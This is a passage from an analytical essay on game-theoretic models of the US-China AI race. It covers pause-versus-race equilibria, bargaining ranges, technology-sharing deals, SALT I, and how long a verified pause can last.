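Secrecy can help in *Racing to the Precipice* because its teams choose their level of safety once and never respond to one another. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that such a model leaves out questions about observing a rival and coordinating over time. Learning that a rival is close may tempt a state to cut corners, but if the two sides can see each other's actions, they can punish cheating.

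The United States and China each know roughly how good the other's released models are, but not its unreleased ones. If winning the race would be decisive and the gap is narrow, publishing more precise comparisons could make both sides less careful. If the two governments had agreed to hold back, the same information might help them keep the agreement.

### Whether a wide gap is safer

Much of the disagreement comes from what each model allows the trailing side to do.

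| Model | How the race is decided | Who can cause the disaster | Can a state wait and learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The higher score always wins | The winner | No |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The higher score is more likely to win | The winner, or both in an extension | No |
| Stafford and colleagues | Either state may win when it deploys | Either state, when it deploys | Yes |

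The case for a wide gap is strongest when the leader is almost certain to win, both sides know this, and the loser can do no harm. The leader can then use its advantage for safety. Uncertainty about who will win makes the gap less valuable. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a wide gap can also be safer, provided the trailing power is too weak to gain much from a gamble or does not much mind losing.

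The case is weakest when the trailing power is hostile and able to deploy dangerous technology before the leader has won. China seems closer to this description than to that of a weak trailing power, because it is seven months behind on average, has capable developers and has reason to fear American dominance. This assumes that a country with a model several months behind the frontier could still win a decisive contest. If it could not, China would have less reason to gamble.

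Stafford and colleagues warn outside countries against treating their results as a general reason to widen or narrow the gap between great powers. They suggest that reducing enmity, or persuading both powers not to deploy a dangerous technology, might work better. This seems right, because trying to widen the gap could first create a dangerous rival, one that is desperate but still able to compete. It could also increase enmity, which raises the risk in all three models. The models cap enmity at 1, so none of them covers a state that would rather see a disaster than lose.

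In *Racing to the Precipice*, a trailing state with an enmity of 0.5 expects a payoff of 0.05 when the gap is 0.05, and 0.3 when the gap is 0.3. It does better further behind because the leader is more careful, and it would rather be subordinate than destroyed. It might even welcome a wider gap if a race were unavoidable and overtaking impossible, but a trailing power would not necessarily accept a gap just because it is safer.

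The trailing state would do better under an agreement that made both sides completely safe and gave each an even chance of success than it would with any gap. The agreement would be worth 0.75 to it, while even the widest gap is worth only 0.5. If its enmity were 1, the agreement would be worth 0.5 and every gap would be worth nothing. The model contains no such agreement, so it cannot show whether a state would hold out for one.

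These models also assume that states inherit the gap or that it changes by chance. A real trailing power can try to close it, or ask for something in return for staying behind. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examine a bargain in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. They find that when the rewards of being ahead are high, the two states can avoid a race only if the gap between them is in a middle range.

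## When one power would pause and the other would not

A gap in capability can leave the leading power willing to pause while the trailing power still prefers to race. Roussel and colleagues show this in a model where two states each choose once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. Their May 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The algebra is sound, so the value of the result depends mostly on how they define a pause.

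### How the gap enters the decision

The model has five quantities:

- The gap combines computing power, research progress and economic size into one measure of the leading power's advantage.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, C, uses the same scale. If C is 2, a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Both states pay this cost, whoever causes the disaster.
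- The uncertainty, σ, determines how easily luck can overturn the gap.
- The safety level, s, is the probability that the winner's system is safe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk from racing on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, of over 2,700 people, between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Roussel and colleagues describe 15% as an estimate of the tail risk and note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%.

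Precautions slow a state down, so a state that races against a pausing rival gains 1 − s, or 0.15, in effective capability. A state with an effective lead of d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/σ)). If the gap and σ are both 0.2, the leading power wins 73% of the time when both states make the same choice. If only the trailing power races, it narrows the gap to 0.05 and raises its chance of winning from 27% to 44%.

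### Four thresholds and four worlds

Each state has two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, it pauses if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it pauses even if its rival races. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B be (1 − s)/σ. The thresholds are then:

- If the rival pauses: qW(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1
- If the rival races: qsW(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1

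With W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.2, they simplify to 3.52q − 1 and 6.33q − 1. The trailing power has the stronger rival, so its q is larger and it must have a greater fear of losing control before it will pause. The table gives the results, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses when C is above | Pauses if its rival races when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Either power, no gap | 0.76 | 2.16 |
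| Leading power, gap of 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| Trailing power, gap of 0.2 | 1.57 | 3.63 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony the only equilibrium is a joint pause, and in Preemption it is a joint race. In Trust both are equilibria. In Subversion the leading power pauses and the trailing power races.

If C is 1 and the two powers are level, they are in Trust, because 1 lies between 0.76 and 2.16. If C is still 1 but the gap is 0.2, they are in Subversion. The payoffs show why, with the leading power's listed first in each cell.

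| | Trailing power pauses | Trailing power races |
|---|---|---|
| Leading power pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.50, 0.31 |
| Leading power races | 0.60, 0.02 | 0.47, 0.08 |

The leading power is better off pausing whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and racing would add a 15% risk of disaster if it won. The trailing power prefers to race in either case, since it values a 44% chance of a riskier victory more than a 27% chance of a safe one. When only the trailing power races, the total risk of disaster is about 7% (44% of 15%), compared with 15% when both race.

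At the same gap, both powers race when C is 0.5, because the leading power no longer fears disaster enough to pause alone. When C is 2, both pause, because the leading power pauses in any case and C now exceeds the trailing power's threshold of 1.57.

Once the gap exceeds about 0.12, no value of C makes both a joint pause and a joint race stable, so reassurance alone cannot move the powers from one to the other.

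The outcome is also sensitive to the other numbers. Halving σ to 0.1 turns the case with a gap of 0.2 and a C of 1 into a joint race, because the gap then matters more and a leader that pauses alone gives up too much. Lowering W from 1 to about 0.78 turns the same case into a joint pause, because the trailing power would then keep 22% of a winner's payoff even if it lost. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, the trailing power's lower threshold would rise from 1.57 to 2.23. But the model uses the same number for the danger and speed of racing, so it cannot represent a shortcut that is fast and only slightly dangerous.

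### A pause that somebody still wins

When both states pause in this model, one of them still wins. The probabilities of winning and losing add to 1, and the current gap between the states determines the odds. A "pause" is therefore more like careful development that ends in safe superintelligence, and the trailing power refuses it because it expects to come second. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but their formulas include no chance that nobody builds it.

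*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the opposite assumption. If both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence and each gets zero. If only one side builds, it is certain to get there first. A side whose rival pauses should then pause too if the chance of disaster is above 1/(1 + k), where k is the harm from a disaster divided by the benefit of winning. If k is 9, the threshold is 10%. The threshold does not depend on each side's odds of winning if both race, so it is the same for a leading power and a trailing power with the same values.

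Applying this assumption to Roussel and colleagues' numbers changes the leading power's behaviour most. Let v be the value of a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, on the scale where a safe loss is 0 and a safe win is 1. Racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so a state should keep the pause if C is above (0.85 − v)/0.15. If both powers put v at 0.5, both need a C above 2.33. The trailing power's threshold rises somewhat, from 1.57, but the leading power's rises from below zero, because much of its willingness to pause came from expecting to win during the pause.

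The asymmetry can return if the powers value the stop differently. A leading power that puts v at 0.6 would need a C above 1.67, and a trailing power that puts it at 0.4 would need a C above 3. The trailing power would then object to living under the freeze, whereas in the original model it objects to the final outcome.

Which assumption is better depends on the proposal. A pause with a restart date, such as Plan A, eventually produces a winner, so the model of Roussel and colleagues describes it reasonably well if the gap lasts until the restart. The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition that lasts until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe. If governments expect that agreement to take decades, the LessWrong version fits better. But its assumption that a lone builder always wins is too strong, because a rival that noticed in time could start building again.

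### Whose fear has to rise

Roussel and colleagues argue that a joint pause is becoming more plausible because people now think losing control of AI would be worse than they used to. They cite a March 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, a YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans saw risks to humanity, and the government safety institutes that followed.

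This is evidence of concern, but much of it comes from the United States, and the argument depends more on how much China, the trailing power, fears disaster. With a gap of 0.2, a leading power that put C at zero would still pause if its rival did, since a disaster would also deprive it of victory. The trailing power would have to put C above 1.57, and American opinion polls are weak evidence of whether Beijing does. The polls would matter more under the LessWrong assumption, where the leading power also needs a strong fear of disaster.

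*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to bring more benefit than harm. It presents the model as proof that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, but does not predict that one will happen.

The exchange of September 2026 looked like Subversion only if we treat Amodei as speaking for the United States. President Trump called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). His position was closer to Preemption, where neither power would pause.

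### Slowing down without a finish line

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), instead of choosing once. The model has no winner. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability, which is the sum of its past progress, and falls with its rival's.

A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, there is a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard never falls as the frontier moves further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause because existing systems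 remain dangerous until the threshold catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh study a cooperative strategy they call pacing. The firm that is behind races until it draws level, and the firm ahead chooses when to slow down so the other can catch up. Once level, both firms race if they are below the safety threshold, move along with the threshold when they reach it, pause if they are slightly above it, and race if they are far above it.

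Here a trailing firm cooperates by continuing to race. Its progress shortens the leader's wait and adds no danger, since the danger depends only on the frontier. An outside observer would see one side slow down and the other press ahead, as in Subversion, but in this case both would be moving toward joint restraint.

### Three levels of danger

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give a joint race from the safety threshold the same value as it has under the true, changing hazard. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, safety advances at half the maximum speed, each unit of a firm's own capability multiplies its profit by e² (about 7.4), and each unit of its rival's capability divides that profit by e (about 2.7).

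| Effective hazard in the example | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing is not |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not |

The cutoffs arise because a firm that races gains half a unit more capability per unit of time than one that keeps pace with safety. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5, so a hazard below 0.5 is worth accepting. If the rival will race anyway, a firm that slows down gives up 2 × 0.5 = 1, so only a hazard above 1 justifies slowing alone. Between 0.5 and 1, a firm should slow down if it expects its rival to do the same.

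In general, the cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the effect of a firm's own capability on its profit and β is the harm from its rival's capability. The more the firms can hurt each other, the wider the range in which both outcomes are stable. Restraint is therefore still possible under stronger rivalry in this model, because racing together is less rewarding when more of each firm's gain is the other's loss.

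Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing stops being an equilibrium. If the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

#### How much trust the leader needs

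Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader starts on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower starts at 0.10. If the leader races at once, it gets 0.345 for each unit of its starting profit. If it slows down and the follower keeps racing after drawing level, the leader resumes racing and gets 0.340. If the follower instead stops racing when it draws level, the leader gets 0.370 by Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

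The leader therefore risks about 0.005 to gain about 0.025, so it should slow down if it sees more than roughly a 17% chance that the follower will also slow down once level. This low threshold depends on the gap being narrow. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the leader will let the follower catch up only if the gap is below about 0.29. Slowing down hurts the leader immediately, but the follower's restraint starts to benefit it only once the two are level. If the gap is wide, that benefit comes too late to make up for the loss.

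Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the safety threshold slows down no matter how far behind the follower is, because avoiding the danger justifies slowing down even if the leader gets nothing in return.

Restraint can also come too late. With the same constant hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced firms will pause only if the frontier is within about 0.06 of the safety threshold. If it is further away, the wait is so long and dangerous that they do better by racing. *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by the same economists, assumes that the danger comes from developing new technology and ends when development stops, so the 0.06 limit applies only if existing systems stay dangerous and nobody can switch them off.

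#### Which equilibrium the rivals reach

In the middle range, the rivals' payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium they reach, and *Racing to Ruin* examines how beliefs can. In its model, a firm that stops cannot restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When the danger is high enough that both firms would rather stop together from the start, low trust makes disaster certain, while intermediate trust allows either an immediate stop or an endless race. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

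Each firm would also like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. Faster detection reduces the downside of waiting for confirmation, so at intermediate levels of trust, a small improvement in detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early. Further improvement restores it. The paper opens with an exchange at Davos in January 2026, in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Because both statements depend on others acting, they are consistent with either a pause or an endless race.

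### What a hidden model is worth

Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can hide new capabilities for a fixed lag of length L, and assume that a capability brings profit and danger only after that lag. A firm that secretly races for the whole lag gains a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if its rival then races too.

With the same profit figures and a constant hazard of 0.6, joint pacing can be sustained only if the lag is below about 0.09 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9 it can be sustained with a lag of up to 0.61, and at 1 or above with any lag. A government that thinks the danger is moderate therefore needs much better information about its rival than one that thinks the danger is high. Even at high danger, a joint race is also an equilibrium in this version, so good information makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

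Placing outside evaluators in each company, as in the first step of Amodei's plan, could shorten the lag. But Beijing would learn nothing from evaluators who report to American companies or the American government unless somebody shared their findings.

### From firms to states

Several features of the model have to change before it can describe two states:

- A firm in the model loses only its profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also counted the losses to society would find restraint easier. A government has reason to count at least the losses of its own citizens.
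- A firm that falls behind loses profit gradually. A state that fears subordination may expect a cliff, where a slightly larger gap costs it its independence. A leading state may then need far more than 17% confidence before it lets its rival catch up, since a rival that kept going could push it over the edge.
- Both firms have the same top speed. A state with a tenth of its rival's chips might take much longer to draw level, which delays the repayment that makes the leader's slowdown worthwhile.
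- Only the frontier creates danger. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower past a certain level of capability can cause a global catastrophe of its own, and its risk depends on its own safety knowledge. If a trailing state works with weaker precautions, its race to catch up is no longer a harmless part of cooperation.
- Each firm makes decisions as a single mind with fixed aims. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their model, and point to the four-year American presidential cycle. A leading state may begin a slowdown under one president and abandon it under the next, before the trailing state has caught up.

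Among these changes, a government's concern for its citizens makes restraint easier, while unequal speeds and the fear of subordination make it harder. If the follower's system is also dangerous, slowing down is less safe for the leader, but the follower has a reason to be careful. The LessWrong essay's author notes in a reply to readers that, in the essay's model, a joint pause can become the only equilibrium at high levels of danger if the loser's system can also cause a disaster.

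### Whether parity has to come first

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, parity is neither sufficient nor necessary for both powers to pause. Two evenly matched powers still race if C is below 0.76, and they may race out of distrust if C is between 0.76 and 2.16. Two powers separated by a gap of 0.2 both pause if C is 2.

The paper's formulas can also show what happens if an agreement changes the odds of winning after a pause, though the paper does not make this calculation. Suppose the gap is 0.2, W is 1, and either power can break the agreement and race from where it stands today. For the agreement to hold, the trailing power's chance of winning after a joint pause must be high enough to keep it from racing, but low enough that the leading power does not race either.

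| C | Trailing power's chance of winning that both would accept |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 34% |
| 1 | 31% to 40% |
| 2 | 24% to 53% |

A freeze gives the trailing power 27% and parity gives it 50%. When C is 2, both powers would accept either. When C is 1, the trailing power refuses the freeze and the leading power refuses parity, but both would accept a deal that modestly improved the trailing power's prospects over a freeze. When C is 0.5, almost no deal would satisfy both. If C were 1 and the gap had already closed, neither power would gain by leaving a joint pause, so the leading power objects to giving up its lead.

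Fudenberg and Koh's model leads to a similar disagreement. They prove that level firms can sustain joint pacing in the middle range by threatening to race forever if either breaks the deal. Under their profit formula, and if violations are detected immediately, the same threat also supports a freeze between unequal firms. The table compares outcomes for a gap of 0.1 and an effective hazard of 0.9, with each payoff measured against that firm's starting profit.

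| Outcome | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep pace with safety, and the gap stays | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| The follower catches up, then both keep pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| Both race | 0.345 | 0.345 |

Both firms prefer either kind of restraint to a race, but the leader wants the freeze and the follower wants to catch up. The leader's threat to race if the follower starts catching up is also hard to believe, because racing would give the leader 0.345 and letting the follower draw level would give it 0.370. With a gap above about 0.29, the leader would rather race than wait, so the threat is more convincing. Above the upper hazard cutoff, racing forever is not an equilibrium and the threat fails at any gap. A leader on the safety threshold then slows down first, which lets the follower draw level.

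In both models, a leading power that fears disaster enough will slow down while it is still ahead, so restraint does not require parity. Whether the trailing power joins it depends on the odds it expects after the pause, or on whether it may catch up in the meantime.

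## Terms that unequal powers could both accept

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when both would do better to agree on the likely result without fighting. In his example, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. These splits form the bargaining range, which exists because a fight wastes $40 that the two could have shared.

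The result assumes that there is one true probability that each side would win, that neither side prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share of the same average value, and that the prize can be divided. In an AI race, the risk of catastrophe takes the place of the losses from war.

### A range of divisions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that control of advanced AI is worth 100. If the two powers race, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything. If they avoid catastrophe, the leading power has a 70% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 70% of 80, or 56, to the leading power and 30% of 80, or 24, to the trailing power.

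Their demands add up to 80, but an agreement that prevented the catastrophe would leave 100 to divide. The leading power could receive anything from 56 to 76, and both would be at least as well off as in a race. A 70/30 division falls within this range, but an equal division does not, because the leading power would get 50, less than the 56 it can expect from racing. It would accept an equal division only if the risk of catastrophe reached about 29%, when its expected share from racing would fall to roughly 50 (70% of 71).

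A share could mean income from AI, access to the best systems or votes in a jointly run project. These are easier to divide than control, but a state that fears for its independence may not value a share in proportion to its size. Suppose the trailing power thinks any share below 45 out of 100 would leave it subordinate, and values subordination at zero. It would turn down a guaranteed 30 for a 24% chance of winning everything. It needs at least 45 and the leading power needs at least 56, which add up to more than 100, so no division satisfies both.

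Fear of losing control has the opposite effect. If the powers value a catastrophe at −50 instead of 0, racing is worth only 46 to the leading power and 14 to a trailing power that values shares in proportion to their size. Both would now accept an equal division.

### When the trailing power expects to draw level

In the original example, the trailing power accepts 24 because it has only a 30% chance of winning. If it believes it will catch up before the race ends, it expects a 50% chance and needs 40. The table shows how both powers' demands change with the risk of catastrophe if the leading power still puts its chance at 70%.

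| Risk of catastrophe | Leading power needs | Trailing power needs | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 | 45 | 108 | No division satisfies both |
| 20% | 56 | 40 | 96 | A range of 4 points |
| 30% | 49 | 35 | 84 | A range of 16 points |

The range disappears when the risk falls below about 17%. Safer technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, because racing wastes less of what the powers want.

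The table fits two situations. The powers may disagree about the odds. A 70% chance and a 50% chance cannot both be right, so better information could restore the range. Or they may agree that the leading power would have a 70% chance of winning a race today but only a 50% chance in a few years. Better information would not help then, because neither power is mistaken.

### Disagreement and bluff

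Fearon explains why two rational states that disagree about the odds often don't compare what they know. A state that exaggerates its strength may get better terms, so its rival has little reason to believe a claim that is easy to make. A state that proves its strength may lose some of it by revealing its plans.

Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It repeatedly offered a compromise, but Russia made no real concessions. Japan could not convince Russia just by praising its own army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

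A trailing power could demand a larger share if it showed that its best secret AI model nearly matched the leader's, but the demonstration might reveal how the model was built or prompt tighter export controls.

The leading power may then gamble on a low offer. Suppose it doesn't know whether its rival has a 30% or a 50% chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. Either kind of rival would accept an offer of 40, which would leave the leading power with 60. An offer of 24 would leave it with 76 if the rival is weak, but a strong rival would refuse, and the race that follows would be worth 40 to the leading power. The low offer is better on average if the leading power thinks there is less than a 44% chance that its rival is strong. It might therefore knowingly accept a 40% chance of a race that the higher offer would have prevented.

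Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that uncertainty cannot explain every failure to reach a peaceful settlement. In the late 1930s, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. By the same reasoning, Washington and Beijing could learn more about each other and discover that one wanted more than the other would concede.

### Control that cannot be divided

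Even if only one state can control the first superintelligence, the two powers could hold a lottery for control. If control is worth 100 to each power and losing is worth 0, a lottery that gives the leading power a 70% chance and the trailing power a 30% chance is worth 70 to the leading power and 30 to the trailing one. Both would expect to do better than in a race with the same odds and a 20% risk of catastrophe. Fearon mentions that Mafia dons have apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts among families.

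The lottery is weak because the loser can start racing after the draw. Powell compares the problem to arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. He concludes that indivisible prizes do not remove the bargaining range, because some arrangement is still better for both sides than fighting. They fail to reach it because neither can trust the other to accept a bad result.

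### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Powell describes a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. This problem arises when power is shifting.

Suppose both powers agree that the leader would have a 70% chance of winning a race today for a prize worth 100, but that the trailing power will soon be level. Once level, the trailing power can threaten to race unless it gets better terms. If a race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, the trailing power can insist on 40. That leaves the leader up to 60, which is more than the 56 it expects from racing now. If the risk is only 10%, the trailing power can insist on 45, and the leader would do better to race now for an expected 63 than to keep at most 55.

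Both powers would prefer to keep a 70/30 division permanently, but the trailing power cannot bind itself to accept the smaller share after it becomes stronger. Fearon makes a similar argument about Russia before the First World War. Russia might have wanted to promise Austria and Germany that it would not press too hard in the Balkans, but no one could have enforced the promise once Russian power had grown. A declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later and may attack or race to avoid it.

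According to Powell, bargaining between two states that care a great deal about the future breaks down in this way when a sudden shift in the chance of winning is larger than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the prize that conflict destroys. This limit is 11 percentage points when d is 10% and 25 points when d is 20%. The shift from 30% to 50% is 20 points, so it prevents a deal when d is 10% but not when d is 20%. A slow shift is easier to manage, because the declining state can take better terms early to make up for worse ones later.

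A concession can shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell finds that the two sides can still reach a deal if each concession shifts the balance only a little. This is another reason for the leading power to offer chips, which it can sell in batches, instead of model weights.

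### Paying the trailing power to stop

The leading power could pay the trailing power to stop racing. A single large payment would not work without someone to enforce the contract, because the trailing power could take the money and keep racing.

Regular payments have a different weakness. Suppose that after the trailing power stops its research, its chance of winning a race drops from 30% to 20%, then 10%, then zero. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, the payment needed to keep it out of the race falls from 24 a year to 16, then 8, then nothing. The leading power has no reason to pay more. If the trailing power foresees this, it will refuse to stop.

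Stafford and Trager find that a deal in which the leading power pays the trailing power not to race can fail from the start if both expect the payments to end once the gap between them reaches a certain size. The trailing power will resume racing just before the gap gets that wide, which gives the leading power reason to stop paying slightly earlier, and so on back to the present. The deal can survive if discoveries come slowly enough, because the last payments may then continue for a long time. It can also survive if the leading power always has reason to fear accidents caused by its rival.

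A promise to share the benefits after the race may be even weaker, because if the winner gains a decisive advantage, the loser cannot force it to share them. Giving the trailing power access to the leader's models during the agreement would help sooner, but the leader can cut off that access if the models run on its own servers. The trailing power needs to keep its ability to return to the race or have another source of leverage, such as a nuclear deterrent that AI cannot overcome.

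### The "IAEA solution"

Stafford and Trager propose sharing technology so that the trailing power keeps this ability. They named the idea after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they are not building bombs.

In the model, two states accumulate knowledge of ordinary AI. In each period a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. The state that finds it first receives a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

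Under the deal, only the leading power does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the trailing power one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leading power fails to share, or the trailing power starts its own research, both race from then on. Accidents are rarer because only one state experiments, and it shares only what it has already tested.

Sharing can work where payments fail because it keeps the trailing power from falling further behind. The trailing power's threat to resume racing stays about as strong for years, so the leading power still has a reason to share. Sharing has the greatest advantage over payments when ordinary discoveries are frequent but transformative AI is far away, because under a payment deal those discoveries would soon make the gap too wide for the threat to matter.

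#### Neither too close nor too far behind

In one example from the paper, a state doing research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. The winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. The results depend on how many discoveries separate the two states.

| Gap | Trailing power | Leading power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
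| 2 discoveries | Would stop | Would share | Deal |
| 3 or more | Would stop | Prefers to race | Race |

A trailing power won't give up the race if it is very close behind and has a good chance of overtaking, and a leading power won't share if it is so far ahead that it is confident of winning.

A deal can be easier to reach when losing the race would be worse. If the harm from losing drops from 4 to 1, the leading power refuses to share at any gap because it has less to fear. The gap does not always have to be in the middle. If ordinary AI brings only small benefits, a trailing power that is far enough behind drops out without being offered anything. If the benefits are very large, no gap allows a deal.

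Stafford and Trager also find that some deals still hold when one state cannot observe the other's research at all. Real agreements would probably need some verification, though, which brings costs and delays.

#### What the trailing power gives up

The leading power still wins in this model. When it discovers transformative AI, it stops sharing and its rival suffers the loss. With the numbers above, the discovery takes 25 periods on average. A state that expects to lose its independence then may accept the delay if it has no better chance, but it would have reason to leave the deal as the end approached. The model assumes that neither state can tell when the end is near, which weakens this incentive.

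The offer may also be worth less to China than it is in the model. Chinese developers already copy American AI models, so older discoveries might add little. More chips would add much more, but sharing methods for making AI safe would shrink the American lead less and would also reduce the danger from Chinese development.

Stafford and Trager use the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical example. Many countries objected to the original American and Soviet draft, which would have barred them from nuclear weapons and given them little in return. The final treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Several of these countries were close enough to building a bomb that the superpowers found the promise worth making, but most were far enough away that they were willing to accept the deal.

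The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a mixed record. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. Some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. The treaty is also weak evidence about rival great powers, because it let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their bombs and so never required one of them to leave the decisive weapon to another. Many of the countries that gave up the option of building nuclear weapons could also rely on a nuclear-armed ally.

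### SALT I

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) are a closer example of negotiation between unequal rivals. On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed an Interim Agreement that limited launchers for long-range nuclear missiles for five years. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists the numbers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
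|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launch tubes, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

Either side could add submarine tubes above its starting level only by dismantling older launchers. The Soviet Union started with 2,358 launchers and the United States with 1,710, so the Soviet total was 38% higher.

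Washington accepted this because it led in other ways. According to an article in the Congressional Record (1972), the Nixon administration pointed to American advantages in multiple warheads, long-range bombers, overseas bases and technology in general. Multiple warheads alone could more than make up for having fewer missiles. For example, in a hypothetical case, 1,000 missiles carrying three warheads each can hit more targets than 2,000 missiles carrying one each.

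Senator Henry Jackson disagreed. He argued that "you cannot freeze technology" and that technology could not substitute for numbers in a permanent treaty. If Soviet engineers also learned to put several warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union's larger number of launchers would give it more warheads than the United States. The American advantages might fade while the unequal limits stayed in place.

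Jackson proposed an amendment asking that a future treaty not limit American intercontinental forces to levels below the Soviet Union's. The administration came to support it, according to *The Aftermath of SALT*. The Senate adopted it on 14 September by 56 votes to 35 (Voteview, *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*).

Equality also depended on which weapons the two sides counted. In statements collected by Arms Control Wonk (2009), Jackson wanted to count land-based missiles, submarine missiles and intercontinental bombers. This left out shorter-range American aircraft that could reach the Soviet Union from carriers, so a Soviet negotiator could reasonably have called the two sides' forces unequal even if they were equal by Jackson's count.

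SALT I shows that a state can accept lower numbers if it has other strengths. A state can also accept them in exchange for a concession, as Japan did when it agreed to a smaller fleet in return for limits on Pacific bases. An AI agreement might let one power keep more chips while the other kept an advantage in robotics or manufacturing. But chips are easier to count than engineers' skill in using them, and better methods could quickly upset the balance. An agreement that expired soon would let the powers adjust its terms, but it would also give the side gaining ground an early chance to demand more.

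## How long a verified pause can last

A joint pause is safe for a power only while it could discover a breakout by the other power and respond before losing its position. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper from November 2026, the economist Li Gan models how long that remains true. The time to respond shrinks during the pause, even if both powers comply and the gap between their best models never changes.

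### How long the leading power could stop alone

Catch-up time is how long the trailing power needs to reach a leading power that has stopped. Each month, the trailing power's own research closes a fixed amount, a, of the gap. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as less remains to copy. If the gap is G when the leading power stops, the catch-up time is T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a is the ratio of the trailing power's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at that moment.

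If research speeds are steady, a trailing power that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up would get about 80% of its progress from diffusion at first. In that case, u is about 3.9 and δ is about 13% a month. The trailing power closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

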